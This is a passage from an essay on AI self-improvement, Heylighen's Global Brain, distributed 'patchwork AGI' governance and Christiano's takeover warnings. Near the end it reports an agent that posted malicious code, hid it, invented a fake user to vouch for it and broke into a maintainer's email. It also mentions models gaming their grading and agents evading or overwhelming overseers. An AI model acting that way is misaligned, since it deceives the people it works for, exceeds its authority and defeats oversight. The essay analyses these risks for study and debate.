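Inventing a method is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison covers only one human method, so it is weak evidence about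 AI research in general. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and contrasts them with tasks where success is easy to check, on which AI agents do make progress.

Heylighen might see the start of a plateau in these results. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers another interpretation, in which self-improvement is a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each category of work that helps build the next AI. Each curve rises steeply and then flattens, while a more capable model starts on the next. Reproducing papers would be near the top of its curve and inventing methods near the bottom. Progress would level off only when no new curves were left, or when the next one was too difficult to start. We can't yet tell whether the curve for inventing methods is too difficult to start, and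 a low score in 2026 is weak evidence that it is, since scores on reproducing papers were also low two years earlier.

### How much warning people would get

If self-improvement levelled off below AI+, there would be no intelligence explosion. A ceiling far above human level would be much less reassuring. In the model with r = 0.5, half of the total gain comes in the first step and three-quarters in the first two. A process can therefore make most of its gains before anyone has enough data to see that it is slowing down. How much time people have depends on how long each step takes, which the fixed-point argument does not address.

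A shortage of compute would help more, because companies need time to build data centres and outsiders can watch them do it. Companies develop better algorithms internally, and outsiders may learn of them late. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. It published this judgement on November 5, almost four months later.

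Testing may not settle whether self-improvement levels off. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that progress could outpace efforts to assess risks and develop safeguards, though it also sees reasons progress might slow.

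Companies could give earlier warning by publishing more about their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at AI research in that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

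## Superintelligence spread across people and machines

Heylighen thinks a network can avoid the limits he sees in a lone AI, because it includes people who already deal with the world and care what happens in it. He starts from distributed cognition, in which several people and their tools solve a problem together. In a hospital, for example, a nurse notices a symptom, a machine analyses a blood sample and a doctor puts the results together. Heylighen expects the internet to make such problem-solving possible for the whole planet.

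### How the network learns

In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen outlines a mathematical model of the process. People and devices are agents in a network, and each link between two agents has a weight. "Challenges", which can be problems, questions or opportunities, travel along the links. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the weight of the link that carried it increases.

Suppose a farmer sends a photograph of a diseased leaf to three contacts, and only a plant biologist recognises the disease. If the farmer and the biologist both gain from the exchange, the link between them gets stronger, and the farmer's next photograph is more likely to go to the biologist. After many such exchanges, questions about plants will tend to reach people and programs that can answer them, although nobody planned the route.

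Heylighen thinks users' choices also give the network the values that an isolated AI would lack. His example is Google's original method of ranking web pages, which ranked a page highly if many other pages linked to it and gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. People made most of those links because they had found something useful or interesting, so a program with no interests of its own could sort pages by what mattered to people.

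### Why a lone AI would stay behind

Heylighen also argues that a lone AI could never close the gap with the network, because any advance that helped the AI would help the network too. Suppose the network has 1,000 hypothetical units of intelligence and the AI has 1. If an advance adds 10,000 units to each, the network has 11,000 and the AI has 10,001. The difference is still 999, as Heylighen's argument requires, but the network is now only about 1.1 times as intelligent as the AI, down from 1,000 times.

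If the AI is part of the network, the rest of the network contributes 999 units both before and after the advance, but its share of the total falls from 99.9% to about 9%. So the AI could always be less intelligent than the network and still supply nearly all of the network's intelligence.

Heylighen's case would be stronger if advances multiplied the abilities of both the network and the AI. Multiplying by ten would give the network 10,000 units and the AI 10, so the ratio would stay at 1,000. Something like this can happen when a company releases a tool and millions of people find different uses for it. But people can read, check and decide only so fast, which limits how much they gain from a faster AI. The company may also keep its best tools to itself, as Anthropic did with the version of Claude that worked on the zeta function.

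Part of Heylighen's claim is nearly trivial, because humanity together with all its AI systems can do whatever any one of those systems can do, unless the others interfere. The claim that people will remain essential is much stronger. Testing it would require asking how much the network could still do without them. At present it would soon fail, because people build and repair the machines, and robots cannot yet replace them. But the network could depend on people for this physical work long after it no longer needed their judgement.

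### A team of agents with one owner

A company that runs thousands of AI agents is a hard case for Heylighen. No single agent needs to be superintelligent, so the group's intelligence is distributed, as he predicted. But the group could consist almost entirely of machines, whereas the Global Brain is supposed to include "all people on this planet".

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call a general intelligence of this kind a "patchwork AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people routinely do. Their example is a team of agents that can produce a financial report. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and an agent in charge assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone.

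They also give an economic reason to expect such teams. Using the most capable model for every task would be like paying a surgeon to apply plasters, so businesses will often choose cheaper specialists. Teams of AI agents also have advantages over human teams, since their members can exchange information very quickly and may all be copies of one model.

Tomašev and colleagues allow for human members, but they care about how much those people decide. A collective that set its own objectives and hired people only for specialised or physical tasks would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Heylighen could rightly point out that such a collective would depend on people, but that would not put them in charge, any more than a factory owner's dependence on workers puts the workers in charge.

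The hard case also narrows the disagreement with Chalmers. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so a team of agents that acted as one superintelligent system could count as AI++. Heylighen could be right that superintelligence will be a network but wrong about humanity's place in it.

### The return to Eden

*Return to Eden?* (2013) describes what Heylighen expects the Global Brain to become within a few decades. He gives it what he calls a pragmatic version of four "divine" attributes. The table pairs his definitions with the technologies and trends that Cadell Last listed in a HuffPost summary of the chapter.

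| Attribute | Heylighen's practical meaning | Expected sources |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses and a web whose content programs can interpret |
| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Connected devices, wearable computers and cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing and connected devices |
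| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Higher education, abundance and closer connections between people |

Language models have made the first of these look less far-fetched than it did in 2013, since people can now ask them for help with almost any subject. Nearly free physical goods are further off because robotics has advanced more slowly.

In Heylighen's utopia, the Global Brain helps and challenges people to develop their abilities, and it is still people who keep creating knowledge. He was already defending the idea in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), where he complained that the failures of older ideologies had left either gloom or a relativism in which anything goes.

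Heylighen expects the transition to be difficult. One danger is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one part of a tightly connected system spreads to others, as in a large power cut. Another is what he calls psychological parasites, which spread between people and make them lose touch with reality. People might also lose abilities through a passive, unnatural way of life, or turn against technology because it changes things too quickly. Heylighen thinks nobody can predict the exact effect of these disturbances, because small causes can have large effects in such a system.

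His precautions include a "global immune system". The name suggests defences spread through the network that detect and contain threats, and *The Global Superorganism*, his 2007 article, had already predicted an immune system for computers. Such a system is easier to imagine for computer viruses than for ideas, because software that attacks a power station is plainly harmful, while people disagree about which beliefs are parasites. Whoever ran the defences would also have great power over what others could say.

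### Where benevolence would come from

Engineers can work directly on knowledge, reach and cheap production. Last admits that benevolence is the hardest of the four to justify with mechanisms, so he relies on trends instead. Better educated, wealthier and better connected people seem to be less violent and competitive, so a world with more of all three should be more cooperative. Even if this is true of people, a network made largely of machines would not necessarily aim at human happiness.

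The model of strengthening links does not fill this gap. If a factory and its customer both profit from a deal that pollutes someone else's river, their link would still get stronger. The network would also need a way to count the harm to people outside the exchange.

People's choices are also an unreliable guide to what is good for them. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024), a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, describes how social media companies make money by keeping users on their platforms, partly by showing them emotional material. The algorithms learn from what users do and then influence what they do next. According to Schneider, this strengthens existing beliefs and divides people into hostile groups. The network learns from its users much as Heylighen describes, but it spreads something close to what Heylighen calls psychological parasites.

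In his 2007 article, Heylighen predicted a global consensus about values and standards. He also rejected the worry that a superorganism would be totalitarian, arguing that freedom and diversity would increase. A consensus would make it easier to choose the network's goals, but people can agree on something harmful. Even pursuing the greatest happiness for the greatest number could harm a minority. Benevolence therefore has the least support of the four attributes. The other three would be dangerous without it, because a dictator could use a network that can find anyone and provide anything.

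### Systems that nobody aligned

Heylighen expects a smooth transition with no robot takeover. People and machines would become more capable together, so no separate machine intelligence would suddenly overtake humanity. This argument has some merit, because if many independent systems do similar work, people can compare their answers and replace one that goes wrong.

Schneider also expects a global brain, or perhaps several, but she considers the older vision, for which she cites Heylighen, utopian. She distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one that develops its own goals. A government could use the first for surveillance, and the second might be impossible to control.

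Schneider calls one of the main difficulties the AI Megasystem Control Problem. Different companies build AI services for different purposes, and these services interact across the internet. A company can test and correct its own product, but it has no authority over the combined system and may not be able to predict what that system will do. She compares this to trying to explain how a flock moves by studying a single bird. The system's boundaries may also be unclear, because one app can supply data to several networks at once.

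Some of her evidence is weak. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek began to hoard objects to gain an advantage, but OpenAI had set them to win a game, and the internet is a very different environment. Pricing algorithms are a better example. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research showing that such algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. Customers then pay too much, even though each algorithm may be doing what its owner wants.

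Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think many agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators can't easily inspect what goes on inside a powerful model, but they could monitor the transactions between agents. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous, and other rules would prevent any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

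These measures come closer to a working immune system than anything in Heylighen's forecast. But they are meant for a market separated from the open internet, with a guard on every connection to the outside, whereas Heylighen expects the Global Brain to grow out of the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that agents are valuable because they can affect the world, so each useful connection is a possible route for harm. Agents could manipulate the people who check their actions, or take more actions than those people can review. Anyone who gained control of the central machinery could turn the safeguards off.

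### When the network no longer needs people

A network could also stop serving people without a dramatic failure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because they need human participation. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and they can buy things themselves because somebody needs their work.

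If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to companies that don't. Wages then fall as a share of the economy, and people have less influence over what it produces. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to use one part of society to fix another. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that none of this requires AI systems to seek power together.

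At first, people might become richer but have less say. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

This argument is central to Heylighen's optimism. If he is right that intelligence needs bodies and experience, there is a lasting reason for the network to include people, and they keep their bargaining power. If AI needs only recorded experience and a few hired workers, the network could keep strengthening its most productive links while fewer and fewer of them connect to people.

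The process might still stop before it went that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose influence. People losing their jobs might well interrupt that progress through strikes or elections. Heylighen lists a conservative backlash among the dangers on the road to Eden, but here it could protect people. The backlash would have to come while governments and companies still needed people's votes and work.

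### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano expects the danger to arrive much sooner. He founded the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

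He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", as humans do now, and that people could not stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as calling this "something like a coin flip" over those three years if development continues as fast as possible. His definition refers to systems in the plural, so a network of agents could take over without any one AI outgrowing all the others.

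Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He worries that this rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He cited a test of a Claude agent by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

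This case matters for the Global Brain because a network that learns from its users depends on those users being real and having their own opinions. An agent that can invent users can make harmful code look popular, and the network will then strengthen the wrong links. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want reputation systems that resist fake identities. The agent in this case deceived people just to finish a task, so an AI's lack of a survival instinct is little reassurance.

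A single incident is weak evidence that AI systems could take control of a country, and Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he also put the risk of takeover over the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. He argued that people might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Heylighen's case against the brain in a vat implies that such a system could never become so capable. If that case fails, the Global Brain gives people no separate protection, because a company could build the system without waiting for the rest of the network.

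Distribution would help most if the parts were independent and people could switch them off. It would help much less if the agents all answered to one owner, or if they were copies of one model, since they could then share faults. Distribution could even make a dangerous system harder to stop. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may already have passed parts of its work to others, so overseers who shut it down would also have to find every task it had handed on.
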